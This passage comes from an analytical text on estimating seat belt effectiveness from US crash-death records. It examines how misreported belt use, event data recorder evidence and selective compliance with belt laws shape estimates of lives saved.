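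He then calculated that he would have to move 82 of the 804 survivors, or 10.2 percent, from the belted to the unbelted row to bring the estimate back to 18 percent. Moving the same share of the survivors recorded with lap and shoulder belts, 69 of 674, lowers the estimate for those belts from 36 to 29 percent.

Using a belt whose effectiveness is already known to measure the error in newer records is a good idea, but the 18 percent figure was uncertain, with a standard error of 9 percentage points. If the true effectiveness was 27 percent, there was almost no false reporting and the 36 percent estimate stands. If it was 9 percent, the same steps give a false-report share of 19 percent and a corrected estimate of 21 percent. Cummings and colleagues also argue that errors in the belt records may have made estimates from before 1986 too low, in which case Evans corrected by too much.

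Evans's 10.2 percent figure for false reports also depends on the assumption that nothing else changed between the two periods. Belt use rose, and the people wearing belts in the back in the later period may have differed from those in the earlier one in their crashes, their ages or their companions in the front. If any of these differences affected the estimate, the figure would include their effect.

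Loose occupants bias the estimate in the other direction. A rear passenger's belt also protects the person in front, who is the control, so the comparison understates the belt's effectiveness. If the 20 percent increase in risk from Cummings and Rivara is causal and applies to all of these front occupants, R becomes 0.635/1.2, which raises Morgan's estimate from 36 percent to 47 percent. The same adjustment raises Evans's estimate from 29 percent to about 41 percent.

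A later matched cohort study by Zhu and others used FARS data from 2000 to 2004 and estimated a relative risk of 0.42 for belted people in the back window seats of cars. That is an effectiveness of 58 percent, with an interval of 54 to 62 percent. Estimates for these seats range from 29 to 58 percent, and much of that range comes from differences in assumptions and records that data on more deaths would not resolve.

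## How misreported belt use distorts the estimate

Double pair comparison gives a belt effectiveness of 47.81 percent for the front seats of cars in FARS data from 1977 to 1985. Kahane repeated the calculation on data from 1986 to 1999 and got 61.89 percent. The 14-point gap is about four times its standard error, so chance doesn't explain it.

| Belt use | Driver deaths, 1986–99 | Passenger deaths, 1986–99 | Ratio, 1986–99 | Ratio, 1977–85 |
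|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither belted | 23,476 | 23,579 | 0.996 | 0.983 |
| Only passenger belted | 3,934 | 1,622 | 2.425 | 1.655 |
| Only driver belted | 1,815 | 4,820 | 0.377 | 0.489 |
| Both belted | 11,225 | 12,901 | 0.870 | 0.826 |

The ratios hardly changed in cars where both people wore belts or neither did. But in cars where only one did, the belted person now seems to do much better than the unbelted one. The estimated effectiveness of belts rose from 50 to 63 percent for drivers and from 41 to 58 percent for passengers.

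### Better belts, different crashes or worse records

NHTSA noticed early that estimates of belt effectiveness were rising. Its analysts estimated 55 percent for cars from the 1982–87 data, and Kahane admits that there was at first "perhaps a little wishful thinking" that the older estimates had been low by chance or that belts had improved.

The yearly estimates ran between 28 and 53 percent from 1977 to 1984, reached 55 in 1985 and 61 in 1986, and then stayed between 58 and 69 until 1999. Better belts would have raised the estimate slowly, because new cars replace old ones over many years. But even for cars of model years 1975 to 1979, the estimate rose from 48 percent in the earlier crashes to 63 percent in the later ones, although their belts were the same. A shift towards crashes in which belts work well, such as rollovers, would also have been gradual.

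Belt laws arrived suddenly. New York's took effect in December 1984, and by August 1986, 21 states had them, including nine of the ten most populous. For the first time, an unbelted driver who survived a crash could avoid a fine by claiming to have worn a belt. Kahane concluded that the later estimates are too high because some survivors made this claim and the police believed them.

Cummings, Wells and Rivara, who found an effectiveness of 61 percent in crashes from 1986 to 1998, were less sure that the laws explained everything. They looked separately at states that had no belt law then and got an R of 0.45, or an effectiveness of 55 percent, with an interval of 48 to 61. If fear of a fine were the only cause, the estimate for those states should have stayed near the old figure, which the interval only just reaches.

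They agreed that errors in the belt records could account for the whole rise, but they suspected the errors were in the older records. If the police had sometimes recorded the wrong belt use at random, the estimates from before 1986 would have been too low, and the later ones could be closer to the truth. The rise can therefore be explained in two ways, one implying that belts prevent 45 percent of deaths and the other 60 percent.

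### How a false claim gets into a count of deaths

A surviving driver who lies about wearing a belt can distort the estimate, even though the method counts only deaths. The method groups passenger deaths by whether the driver was belted, so the lie makes it count a passenger's death in the wrong group.

Suppose neither person in a car wears a belt, the passenger dies, and the driver survives and claims to have been belted. The car belongs in the "neither belted" row of the table, but the police report puts it, along with the passenger's death, in the "only driver belted" row. A belt then appears to have saved the driver in a crash severe enough to kill the passenger.

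The 1977–85 counts show how much damage a few such claims can do. The what-if calculations in this part use Kahane's counts but are not his. There were 11,469 cars in which neither person wore a belt and only the passenger died. If the police had recorded 5 percent of those surviving drivers as belted, 573 cars would have changed rows. Passenger deaths beside unbelted drivers would have fallen from 16,786 to 16,213, and passenger deaths beside "belted" drivers would have risen from 589 to 1,162. The driver deaths would have stayed at 16,503 and 288, so

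R = (288/1,162) / (16,503/16,213) = 0.248/1.018 = 0.243.

One false record in twenty would have raised the estimate of belt effectiveness for drivers from 50 to 76 percent. The effect is this large because belts were rare. There were 36 cars with two unbelted people for every car in which only the driver was belted, so even a small share of the first group can outnumber the second.

In the later data, more people wore belts, so the same share of false claims distorts the estimate less. To bring the driver estimate for 1986–99 down to 50 percent, we would have to move about 1,000 of the 4,820 passenger deaths from the "only driver belted" row to the "neither" row. This would mean that roughly 6 percent of the surviving unbelted drivers in such cars falsely claimed to have worn belts, if both people died about as often in these cars as in the earlier period. A modest amount of lying is therefore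 enough to explain the jump.

### Whether the early records were accurate

The same sensitivity is a problem for the early estimate, which NHTSA treats as the true one. If a few of the "belted" survivors in the 1977–85 records were really unbelted, we have to move their cars back to the unbelted group. The next table shows how this changes the driver estimate when unbelted passengers are the control.

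| Error assumed in the 1977–85 records | Cars to move back | True effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50% |
| 0.5% of unbelted surviving drivers recorded as belted | 58 | 45% |
| 1% of unbelted surviving drivers recorded as belted | 116 | 38% |
| 2.5% of unbelted surviving drivers recorded as belted | 294 | about 0 |
| 1% of all unbelted drivers, dead or alive, recorded as belted | 283 | 71% |

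The last row shows the opposite bias. The "belted" group there includes unbelted drivers who died as well as unbelted drivers who lived. Because these misclassified drivers die at the unbelted rate, they make belts look less effective than they are. Cummings, Wells and Rivara had this error in mind. A random error of only about 0.7 percent would make a belt that is really 62 percent effective look 50 percent effective.

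Before 1985 hardly anyone faced a fine for going unbelted, so widespread lying about belt use was unlikely. But even a half-percent error rate can distort the estimate, and the lack of a motive to lie doesn't rule that out. Some people may have exaggerated their belt use out of embarrassment, and some police officers must have ticked the wrong box. The 47.81 percent estimate's agreement with NHTSA's other estimates from that period is better support for it than the assumption that the records were accurate.

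Kahane also shows that the records could be careless even for people who died. Some 1987 to 1989 Volkswagens, Hyundais, Mitsubishis and Yugos had an automatic shoulder belt and no lap belt. Yet FARS lists 65 percent of the belted people who died in them as wearing a lap and shoulder belt, and another 7 percent as wearing only a lap belt. Recording the wrong type of belt is a lesser mistake than getting belt use wrong, but it suggests that some entries were made without anyone looking at the belt.

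### The universal exaggeration factor

Having decided that the early figure was right, Kahane used it to correct the later ones. Belted people had 100 − 47.81 = 52.19 percent of the unbelted risk in the early data and 100 − 61.89 = 38.11 percent in the later data. The universal exaggeration factor (UEF) is the ratio of these:

UEF = 52.19/38.11 = 1.369.

To correct an estimate E* from 1986 or later, multiply the relative risk by this factor:

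E = 100 − 1.369 × (100 − E*).

Correcting for misreported belt use lowers an estimate of 60 percent to 45 percent, and an estimate of 80 percent to 73 percent. The correction multiplies the risk that remains with a belt on, so it takes fewer percentage points off a high estimate, where less risk remains.

Uncertainty in the early data carries over to the factor. Across Kahane's ten random parts of the data, the factor ranged from 0.86 to 1.84, with a standard deviation of 0.259. That is the standard deviation of estimates that each use a tenth of the data, but Kahane's 2018 report lists it as the standard error for the full data. The 2000 report, which also used splits into 15 to 35 parts, gives a standard error of 0.080 for the full data. The 95 percent interval is then about 1.21 to 1.53.

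The word "universal" is a claim that the same factor works for every kind of crash, vehicle and person. Here are some of the tests, from the largest factor to the smallest, with effectiveness rounded to whole percentages:

| Group | Factor | Effectiveness, 1977–85 | Effectiveness, 1986–99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver 30 or under, passenger over 30 | 1.76 | 39% | 65% |
| Frontal impacts | 1.55 | 43% | 64% |
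| Drivers with no sign of drinking or other antisocial behaviour | 1.38 | 43% | 59% |
| Drivers with such signs | 1.36 | 54% | 66% |
| Crashes between vehicles | 1.35 | 35% | 52% |
| Crashes of one vehicle | 1.26 | 64% | 71% |
| Side impacts | 1.26 | 34% | 48% |
| Driver and passenger both men | 1.22 | 56% | 64% |

The factor was almost identical for drinking and sober drivers, which surprised Kahane. He had expected a difference, either because drinking drivers lied more or because the police trusted them less. He had also expected states with tougher enforcement to have more exaggerated estimates. In the 20 states with the most deaths, the factor ranged from 0.89 in Virginia to 3.58 in Indiana, where the early data implausibly showed belts raising the risk of death by 60 percent. Most of this spread is noise, because each state had very few belted deaths before 1986. The standard deviation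 across the states was 0.56, compared with 0.50 when he split the data at random into parts of about the same size.

The state estimates show no sign that the factor varies, but they are a weak test of whether it does. Those two numbers would also fit a real spread between states with a standard deviation of about 0.25, which is enough to matter when correcting an estimate for a single state. The later estimates are more informative because they rest on many more belted deaths. For 1986–99, the estimates for 19 of the 20 states were between 55 and 69 percent, and only South Carolina's, at 45 percent, was near the old national figure.

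The choice of years matters too. Leaving 1985 out of the early period raises the factor to 1.452.

Using this factor, Kahane calculated effectiveness separately for eight types of crash, then weighted the results to match the mix of crashes that killed all unbelted people, including drivers with no passengers. The corrected overall estimate for cars was 45.02 percent, plus or minus 6.5 percentage points. He presents this as reconfirming NHTSA's estimate of 45 percent, but admits that the factor has an element of "assuming what we are trying to prove" and that the later data add no new information about the overall figure.

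The later data can still show how effectiveness differs between types of crash. In cars, the estimated effectiveness of belts was 50 percent in frontal impacts, 74 percent in rollovers and 21 percent in side impacts, but only 10 percent for people sitting on the side that was hit. In LTVs, it was 60 percent overall and 41 percent for people on the side that was hit. Multiplying every risk by the same factor doesn't change the order of the risks, so the ranking of these estimates holds if the factor is the same for all of them.

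### Checking the correction at the roadside

Kahane avoided circular reasoning by comparing the belt use of people killed in crashes with the belt use observers had counted in traffic. This gave him an estimate that did not use survivors' belt records.

Suppose a share U of people in potentially fatal crashes wear belts, meaning crashes that would kill them if they were unbelted. All of the unbelted ones die, as do a fraction 1 − E of the belted ones. The share of the dead who wore belts is then

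F = (1 − E)U / (1 − EU),

which rearranges to

E = (U − F) / (U − UF).

If 65 percent of people wear belts and 50 percent of the dead did, E is 46 percent.

FARS supplies F. U is harder to estimate because people in fatal crashes wear belts less often than people in ordinary traffic. Kahane therefore kept only daytime crashes and removed drivers with signs of alcohol or drug use, bad driving records, licence problems or reckless behaviour. He argued, but couldn't prove, that the remaining drivers and their passengers probably buckled up about as often as everyone else on the road.

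Among 37,713 such people who died in cars in multivehicle crashes from 1991 to 1999, 57.5 percent wore belts. Double pair comparison with the correction estimates that belts are 29 percent effective in these crashes, which include almost no rollovers. That implies belt use of 65.6 percent on the road, or between 63 and 69 percent given the sampling error. Without the correction, estimated effectiveness would be 48 percent and the implied belt use 72 percent.

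Belt use in state surveys averaged 65.6 percent in those years. The exact match is luck, because the surveys mixed cars with other vehicles, and some left out local roads or passengers. NHTSA's national survey found that belt use in cars was 62.8 percent in 1994 and 71.3 percent in 1998. Kahane adjusted for these differences and concluded that the method supported effectiveness estimates of 45 percent for cars and 60 percent for LTVs. The check still depends on police having correctly recorded the belt use of people who died.

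### Whether trained investigators did better than the police

In 2002 Cummings tested the police records another way, by comparing the estimate they gave with one from the records of trained investigators. NHTSA sends these investigators to a sample of crashes, where they inspect the vehicle, study the injuries and interview the people involved. If police officers were fooled and the investigators weren't, the investigators' records should give a lower estimate of effectiveness. The two estimates were similar, and Cummings took this as evidence that the police reports were valid.

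Robertson objected that the comparison showed only that the investigators were as biased as the police. Both sets of records gave effectiveness figures that he found implausibly high. Investigators also know who died when they decide who was belted, and he suspected that some of them, like some police officers, assumed that people who died had not worn belts. That would inflate the estimate even if no survivor lied.

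Kahane gives an example of this reasoning using another item in FARS, driver error. When two vehicles collide head-on, whether a driver survives should depend mostly on things like age and the weights of the vehicles, and very little on who crossed the centre line. Yet FARS records a driving error for 65 percent of the drivers who died in such collisions and only 32 percent of those who survived. If the outcome affects who is recorded as causing the crash, it could also affect who is recorded as wearing a belt.

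Neither side could settle the matter in 2002 because nobody had a record of belt use that did not depend on the survivors or the investigators.

### What the recorders in the cars showed

An event data recorder (EDR) in a car stores information about a crash, including whether the driver's belt was buckled. General Motors began fitting some 1994 models with EDRs that stored belt use and that investigators could read with a commercial tool. By model year 2015, nearly all new cars and LTVs in the United States had an EDR. Starting in 2002, NHTSA's investigators asked owners for permission to download the data from cars in their sample of crashes that required towing.

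There was already good reason to distrust the reports of belt use. People who crash should be belted less often than average, but in 1994 the police recorded 83 percent of drivers in the towed cars as belted and the investigators recorded 77 percent, while observers found 59 percent of drivers belted in daytime traffic.

Kahane's 2018 report compares recorder data with both sets of records. From 2002 to 2015, police reports and recorder data differed for 1,651 of 7,033 drivers. In 1,561 of these cases, the police listed the driver as belted but the recorder showed the belt unbuckled, and in the other 90 the reverse was true. Most of the errors involved drivers who weren't badly hurt. Among drivers with minor injuries or none, the police listed 222 as unbelted, while the recorders showed 1,380.

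The investigators made the same mistake less often. From 2002 to 2008, when they rarely consulted the recorder before deciding, their findings differed from its data for 668 of 3,630 drivers, and in 613 of those cases they had recorded an unbuckled driver as belted. Robertson was therefore right that agreement between police and investigators proved little.

A change in how NHTSA's investigators determined belt use is the closest thing to an experiment in these records. In 2010 they received extensive training in reading cars' event data recorders, and from 2011 they relied on the recorders almost entirely when a download was available. In cars with downloads, recorded belt use fell from 90 percent in 2010 to 69 percent in 2011. In cars without downloads, where investigators still judged belt use the old way, it rose from 92 to 93 percent.

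Apparent effectiveness fell with it. For moderate or worse injuries, a simple comparison of belted and unbelted drivers gives these figures:

| Investigators' records | 2002–08 | 2009–15 |
|---|---|---|
| Cars with a recorder download | 63% | 32% |
| Cars without a download | 74% | 76% |

None of these figures adjusts for crash severity, so 32 percent is not a good estimate of belt effectiveness. But better information about belt use halved the figure, while the figure for the other cars did not change. Differences in crash severity could explain this only if they had changed abruptly in just one group of cars.

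### Recorders and deaths

The estimate of deaths prevented depends on belt use as recorded in FARS. Kahane matched 411 drivers in FARS, from crashes between 2002 and 2015, to recorder readings. The two records differed for 78 of them. FARS listed 64 as belted when the recorder showed an unbuckled belt, and 14 as unbelted when the recorder showed a buckled one.

| Drivers | Belted in FARS | Buckled on recorder | Unbelted in FARS | Unbuckled on recorder |
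|---|---|---|---|---|
| Died | 128 | 114 | 127 | 141 |
| Survived | 143 | 107 | 13 | 49 |

The number of unbelted survivors rises from 13 to 49. FARS listed 37 of those 49 drivers, about three quarters, as belted.

That is far more than the 6 percent that would explain the inflated estimates of 1986–99. Rising belt use explains part of the difference. When the file has more truly belted people and fewer unbelted ones, it takes a larger share of false reports to exaggerate effectiveness by the same amount. The calculation that gave 6 percent gives about 12 percent for cars without recorders in 2002–16. The rest of the gap is harder to explain. The sample is small, and errors about drivers who died may partly cancel the effect of errors about survivors.

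Among the drivers who died, FARS listed 27 as belted when the recorder showed an unbuckled belt, and 13 as unbelted when it showed a buckled one. This is surprising because NHTSA has long assumed that FARS has no overall bias in the belt use of people who died, since the police can often see the belt. If the police overstated belt use among the dead by the same proportion in the 1990s, the 57.5 percent recorded for them in Kahane's roadside check should have been about 51 percent. With road use at 65.6 percent, effectiveness in those crashes would then be 45 percent instead of 29, close to the uncorrected figure of 48. The roadside check is therefore much weaker support for the correction than it seemed in 2000.

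However, the recorder may be the one that is wrong. Kahane notes that some early models defaulted to "not used" if a severe impact cut their power, which would happen mostly in fatal crashes. The disagreements were twice as common in vehicles from before model year 2003 (24 percent) as in later ones (12 percent). He attributes part of this difference to lower belt use in the older vehicles, but less reliable recorders would have the same effect. Recorders also can't detect whether someone has buckled the belt behind their back, and it is unclear how they respond to the belt extenders that some large people use. Of the 1,676 cars with several readings from the same crash, 44 had conflicting readings for the driver, and Kahane counted those drivers as belted.

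### Why the recorders haven't replaced the correction

Kahane calculated an exaggeration factor from the 411 drivers by comparing the share who died in each group. According to FARS, 47.23 percent of the belted drivers and 90.71 percent of the unbelted ones died. (His report prints 143 belted deaths beside the first figure, but that is the number of belted survivors, and the rate requires 128.) According to the recorders, the shares were 51.58 and 74.21 percent. The factor is

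(51.58/74.21) / (47.23/90.71) = 1.335,

with a 95 percent interval of 1.203 to 1.482.

This is very close to the UEF of 1.369, but the UEF corrects a double pair comparison, while the new factor corrects a ratio of death rates within FARS. Sample selection distorts that ratio so badly that it shouldn't be used to estimate effectiveness. The same mistakes in the records can change the two calculations by different amounts.

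For a fairer comparison, Kahane calculated what the old before-and-after approach would have given with these rates. Between 1980–84 and 1986–90, the ratio of belted to unbelted death rates in FARS changed by a factor of only 1.183, with an interval of 1.134 to 1.232. The factor from the recorders is larger than this, and the difference is just about statistically significant.

He offers three possible reasons. The factor based on rates may shift as belt use changes, false reporting may have grown since the 1980s, or some people may already have reported falsely before the laws. The last possibility would mean that the original 47.81 percent was too high. If it explained the whole difference and affected double pair comparison equally, the early relative risk of 0.522 would have to be multiplied by 1.335/1.183, giving 0.589, and effectiveness would fall to about 41 percent. This calculation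 is rough and rests on two large assumptions, but it shows that the recorder data don't simply confirm the old figure.

A direct answer would require double pair comparison using recorder data for both people, but very few cars were usable. Investigators had downloaded the recorders of 9,156 vehicles in the main sample. Only 2,620 of these had a right-front passenger, and because many early recorders stored only the driver's belt use, the passenger's belt use was available in just 985. Most of those crashes killed nobody, and only 40 of the vehicles could be matched to FARS. Among the cars in which the driver or passenger died, no count in the table was higher than ten, and the group with only the passenger belted had two driver deaths and no passenger deaths, so calculating its ratio would require dividing by zero.

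Kahane thought estimating effectiveness this way would take about ten times as many matched cases, and recommended keeping the factor of 1.369 in the meantime, "more by default than as a positive conclusion". He also checked whether the police had begun to use the recorders, which would make the correction too strong. If they had, apparent effectiveness in FARS should have fallen in vehicles with recorders and not in the others. From 2002 to 2016 it stayed near 60 percent for cars and 75 percent for LTVs in both groups. NHTSA staff also read the files on 65 of the matched cases from 2014 and 2015 and found no mention of a recorder.

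### Several estimates near 60 percent

Double pair comparison gives an effectiveness of 62 percent for crashes after 1985, the regressions of Cummings, Wells and Rivara give 61 percent, and Levitt and Porter summarise their results as roughly 60 percent. These methods handle crash severity and sample selection differently, so if one of them had a serious flaw in how it handled either problem, its estimate would probably differ from the others. Their agreement is reassuring on that point.

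The agreement among the three estimates is weak evidence that the true figure is 60 percent, because all three take belt use from FARS. When police record unbelted survivors as belted, all three estimates come out too high. Correcting for this by multiplying Cummings, Wells and Rivara's relative risk by 1.369 lowers their estimate from 61 percent to 47. There is no such factor for Levitt and Porter's method, and their results have other problems, but their belted group would also include misrecorded survivors. Choosing between 45 and 60 percent requires belt-use data that don't depend on what survivors tell the police, such as data from in-car recorders or roadside observers.

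## From effectiveness in a crash to lives saved and the effect of belt laws

Effectiveness (E) measures how well belts prevent deaths in a given set of crashes. Governments usually want totals, such as how many lives belts already save each year or how many more they would save if a law made more people buckle up. We can use E to calculate both, but the second also depends on who obeys the law.

### Counting the people whom belts saved

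Crash files don't identify the people who are alive because of a belt, so we have to infer their number from the belted people who died. Suppose D belted people died, and write E as a fraction. Those D people are the share 1 − E whom the belt failed to save, out of a larger group who would all have died without one. The larger group has D/(1 − E) people in it, so

lives saved = D/(1 − E) − D = D × E/(1 − E).

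If E is 0.45, every 55 belted deaths imply 45 people whom belts saved.

NHTSA's *Occupant Protection in Passenger Vehicles* (2025) lists the drivers who died in 2023 by vehicle and belt use. Applying the formula to them gives:

| Drivers | Belted deaths (D) | E | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 4,236 | 0.45 | 3,466 |
| LTVs | 4,039 | 0.60 | 6,059 |

The total is about 9,500 drivers. Belt use was unknown for another 1,866 drivers who died. If they wore belts as often as the rest, the total rises to about 10,600.

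Fewer belted drivers died in LTVs than in cars, but the formula gives many more lives saved in LTVs because E/(1 − E) rises steeply, from 0.82 when E is 0.45 to 1.5 when E is 0.60. The dispute over whether belts in cars are 45 or 60 percent effective therefore makes a large difference to the estimate of lives saved. At 60 percent, belts would have saved 6,354 car drivers instead of 3,466.

### Which effectiveness figure to use

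NHTSA's estimates of 45 and 60 percent apply to deaths in the front seats. For moderate to critical injuries in those seats, it uses 50 and 65 percent. *Fatality Reduction by Seat Belts in the Center Rear Seat* (Kahane, 2017) estimates how effective belts are at preventing deaths in the back seats, using crashes from 1990 to 2014. The 95 percent intervals are in brackets.

| Seat and belt | Cars | LTVs |
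|---|---|---|
| Front, lap and shoulder belt | 45% | 60% |
| Back window seats, lap and shoulder belt | 54% (51–57) | 75% (73–77) |
| Centre back seat, lap and shoulder belt | 58% (41–69) | 75% (63–84) |
| Centre back seat, lap belt only | 48% (33–59) | 73% (66–78) |

Belts are more effective in LTVs because a larger share of LTV deaths happen in rollovers, where a belt keeps people from being thrown out. Among people in fatal crashes in 2023, 25 percent of the unbelted were thrown completely out of the vehicle, compared with 1 percent of the belted, and 82 percent of those thrown out died. But most of the vehicles used for the back-seat estimates had neither electronic stability control, which prevents many rollovers, nor curtain air bags that inflate in a rollover. If newer LTVs roll over less often, their belts may prevent a smaller percentage of deaths.

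Belts have also changed. A pretensioner pulls the belt tight at the start of a crash, and a load limiter lets it give a little when the force on the chest gets too high. By model year 2008, all new cars and LTVs had both in the front seats. *Effectiveness of Pretensioners and Load Limiters for Enhancing Fatality Reduction* (Kahane, 2013) used double pair comparison to estimate that they lower a belted person's risk of death by 12.8 percent in cars, minivans and car-based SUVs, with an interval of 2.6 to 23.0. That would reduce a relative risk of 0.55 to 0.48 and raise E from 45 to 52 percent. It found no significant effect yet in pickups and other truck-based vehicles.

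Air bags, by contrast, slightly reduce E. NHTSA estimates that frontal air bags cut deaths by 14 percent among unbelted people and 11 percent among belted ones, so an E of 45 percent in a car without air bags becomes about 43 percent in a car with them.

Double pair comparison leaves out people who drive alone, but applying any of these figures to everyone on the road includes them. Drivers made up 76 percent of the car and LTV occupants who died in 2023. Levitt and Porter's estimates include lone drivers and show no sign that belts work less well for them.

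### How NHTSA's model counts lives saved

More than one of a modern car's safety devices may be able to save the same person. Kahane, in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (2015), deals with this by hypothetically removing the devices one at a time, starting with the newest. His example is 381 belted drivers who died in head-on impacts with other vehicles, in cars that had air bags and steering columns that collapse to absorb energy.

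| Device removed | Estimated effectiveness in these crashes | Deaths without it | Lives it saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air bag | 25.3% | 510 | 129 |
| Lap and shoulder belt | 42% | 879 | 369 |
| Energy-absorbing steering column | 12.1% | 1,000 | 121 |

Each step uses the formula above. For belts, 510 × 0.42/0.58 is 369. The model uses 42 percent here rather than 45 because it has separate figures for different types of crash.

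The order of removal affects how much credit each device gets. If we remove the belts first and leave the air bags in place, we apply the formula to the 381 actual deaths and get 276 lives saved by belts, assuming belts are equally effective in cars with air bags. The other 93 people needed at least one of the two devices, and Kahane's order credits them to the belt. He points out that the total would still be 619 lives saved in a different order. His count for belts is therefore higher than the number of extra people who would die if everyone stopped buckling up in the cars they drive now.

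The model estimates that belts saved 15,485 lives in 2012, 7,169 in cars and 8,316 in LTVs. That is more than half of its estimate of 27,621 lives saved by all vehicle safety technologies that year.

In mid-2026, the NHTSA website still gave its estimate for 2017, that seat belts saved 14,955 lives that year. The National Safety Council's *Seat Belts* page puts the total from 1975 to 2017 at 374,276 and lists later estimates as unavailable.

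### Predicting what a belt law will do

To predict the effect of a law, let N be the number of people who would die in a year if nobody wore a belt, and u the share of people who do. If belt users are typical of everyone else, belts save E × u × N of them, and N(1 − E × u) die. When use rises from u0 to u1, deaths fall by E(u1 − u0)N. Dividing by the deaths before the law gives

fall in deaths = E(u1 − u0)/(1 − E × u0).

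With an E of 0.45 and use rising from 15 to 45 percent, the fall is 0.45 × 0.30/(1 − 0.0675), or 14.5 percent.

Wagenaar, Maybee and Sullivan (1988), in *Mandatory Seat Belt Laws in Eight States*, measured how death rates changed in the first eight American states with belt laws. They used monthly deaths per mile driven from January 1976 to June 1986, which included 9 to 19 months after each law. They estimated what the death rate would have been without the law using a time-series model, and compared each state with a neighbour that had no law yet.

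Front-seat death rates in the eight states fell by 8.7 percent relative to the neighbours. The fall was 9.9 percent in states with primary enforcement, where police can stop a driver just for being unbelted, and 6.8 percent in states with secondary enforcement, where they can ticket an unbelted driver only after stopping the car for something else. The laws covered only the front seats, and death rates did not change for people in the back or for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. That makes it less likely that safer roads or better weather caused the fall.

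In most of these states, belt use rose from about 16 to 45 percent within a few months. For that rise, the formula predicts a fall of 14.1 percent, well above the 8.7 percent that Wagenaar and colleagues found.

Cohen and Einav's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003) gives better figures on belt use in individual states, taken from roadside surveys across the country. The next table uses these figures, except for Texas, where the figures come from Wagenaar and colleagues. The predictions assume an E of 45 percent.

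| State | Belt use before and after | Predicted fall in deaths | Estimated fall, state alone | Estimated fall, relative to neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 16% to 52% | 17.5% | 12.4% | 7.1% |
| New Jersey | 18% to 40% | 10.8% | not significant | 24.5% |
| Michigan | 26% to 46% | 10.2% | 8.3% | not significant |
| Illinois | 16% to 36% | 9.7% | not significant | not significant |
| Texas | 15% to 66% | 24.6% | 15.5% | not significant |

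Estimates from individual states are too noisy to test the formula. Wagenaar and colleagues found that Nebraska's death rate rose after its law when they looked at the state alone, but fell by 19.3 percent relative to Kansas. They thought a fall in a single state would have to be at least 6 to 10 percent over 6 to 12 months to be reliably detectable.

Even the combined figure depends on the time-series model. The ratio of front-seat death rates in the eight states to those in their neighbours averaged 1.07 before the laws and 0.89 afterwards, a fall of 17 percent. This comparison does not adjust for earlier trends, which were large. The average death rate in the back seats was also 24 percent lower after the laws, although according to the model the laws had no effect there.

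### Later studies find a gap too

Cohen and Einav had data from every state for 1983 to 1997, so they could compare states that passed laws in different years. They estimated that secondary enforcement raised belt use by about 11 percentage points and primary enforcement by about 22. Average use before the laws was 31 percent, so the formula predicts that deaths would fall by 5.9 and 11.5 percent, respectively.

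*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) repeated the analysis and extended it to 2019. It summarises the original estimates as falls of 4.0 percent for secondary enforcement and 5.9 percent for primary enforcement. With the extra years, the same method gave falls of 3.8 and 9.1 percent.

Anderson and colleagues also used a newer method, because the older one can compare states that adopt a law with states that already have one, which biases the estimate if the law's effect grows with time. The newer method compares states only with those that never had the law in question. The effect of primary laws remained, and the paper's overall estimate of it is 5 to 9 percent. The effect of secondary laws became small and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

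The gap mattered in practice in the 1990s, when the federal government wanted to raise national belt use from 68 to 90 percent and expected this to save 5,536 lives a year. The formula gives a similar figure, a 14 percent fall in about 35,000 occupant deaths, or about 5,000 lives. Cohen and Einav estimated only 1,500 to 3,000.

### How much of the gap is measurement

Some of the gap in the first eight states arises because belt use dropped after the initial rise. One set of surveys in New York found 57 percent of people belted in April 1985 and 46 percent in September. The formula would predict exactly 8.7 percent if belt use averaged 34 percent across the eight states. Average use was probably higher than that, since Texas was still at 66 percent in the first half of 1986, so the drop is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

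Chance may also have contributed. Wagenaar and colleagues used one-tailed tests, in which a fall of 8.7 percent could be statistically significant even with a standard error of 5 points. But chance is a less convincing explanation now that studies with decades of data from every state also find smaller effects than the formula predicts.

### Who starts wearing a belt

The formula assumes that people who obey a new law are as likely to have a deadly crash as people who ignore it. Selective recruitment makes that unlikely.

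NHTSA's figures for 2023 imply that people who still don't wear belts were three to five times as likely as belted people to be in a crash severe enough to kill them if unbelted. In daytime crashes, 6,270 of the people who died were belted and 4,600 were not. If E is 45 percent, those 6,270 deaths imply that 11,400 belted people were in crashes that would have killed them without a belt. Belted people were therefore 71 percent of everyone in such crashes, or 77 percent if E is 60 percent. Yet observers found 91.9 percent of front-seat occupants belted in daytime traffic. The comparison is rough because the deaths include people in the back, who wear belts less often.

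A much smaller difference would explain the result in the first eight states. Suppose that of 100 drivers, 16 already wear belts, 29 start because of the law and 55 ignore it, and that the 55 are twice as likely as the others to have a potentially fatal crash. The table shows the drivers' deaths in arbitrary units, with an E of 45 percent.

| Drivers | Deaths if nobody wore belts | Deaths before the law | Deaths after the law |
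|---|---|---|---|
| 16 already belted | 16 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| 29 who start | 29 | 29 | 16.0 |
| 55 who never start | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| Total | 155 | 147.8 | 134.8 |

Deaths fall by 8.8 percent, almost exactly the drop Wagenaar and colleagues found, even though the belts are as effective as NHTSA estimates. Wagenaar and colleagues warned that even 60 percent belt use nationwide was very unlikely to cut deaths by more than 20 percent, because the people most at risk of a serious crash are the least likely to buckle up.

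Selective recruitment also affects E. Partyka estimated E at 38 percent for the crashes of unbelted people. Using that figure lowers the prediction from 14.1 to 11.7 percent, which closes less than half of the gap. The people who obey a belt law are probably more careful than the average unbelted driver, so E may be higher than 38 percent for them.

Cohen and Einav gave a related reason why their estimate was less than half the government's. They said NHTSA based its calculation on belt use among drivers in fatal crashes, while the national target refers to belt use in ordinary traffic.

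If the riskiest people are the last to buckle up, each extra percentage point of belt use should save more lives when use is already high. Cohen and Einav tested this by adding regression terms that let the effect vary with the level of use, and found no significant variation. However, few states had reached 80 percent belt use by 1998, so their data contain little information about the last people to start wearing belts.

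### Whether belts make people drive worse

The Peltzman effect, in which belted drivers feel safer and take more risks, is another possible explanation, because extra crashes would cancel some of the benefit. More pedestrians and cyclists should then die, because belts don't protect them from the riskier driving.

Potentially fatal crashes would have had to rise by about 6 percent to explain the whole gap in the first eight states. Deaths would then have fallen by 8.7 percent instead of 14.1 percent.

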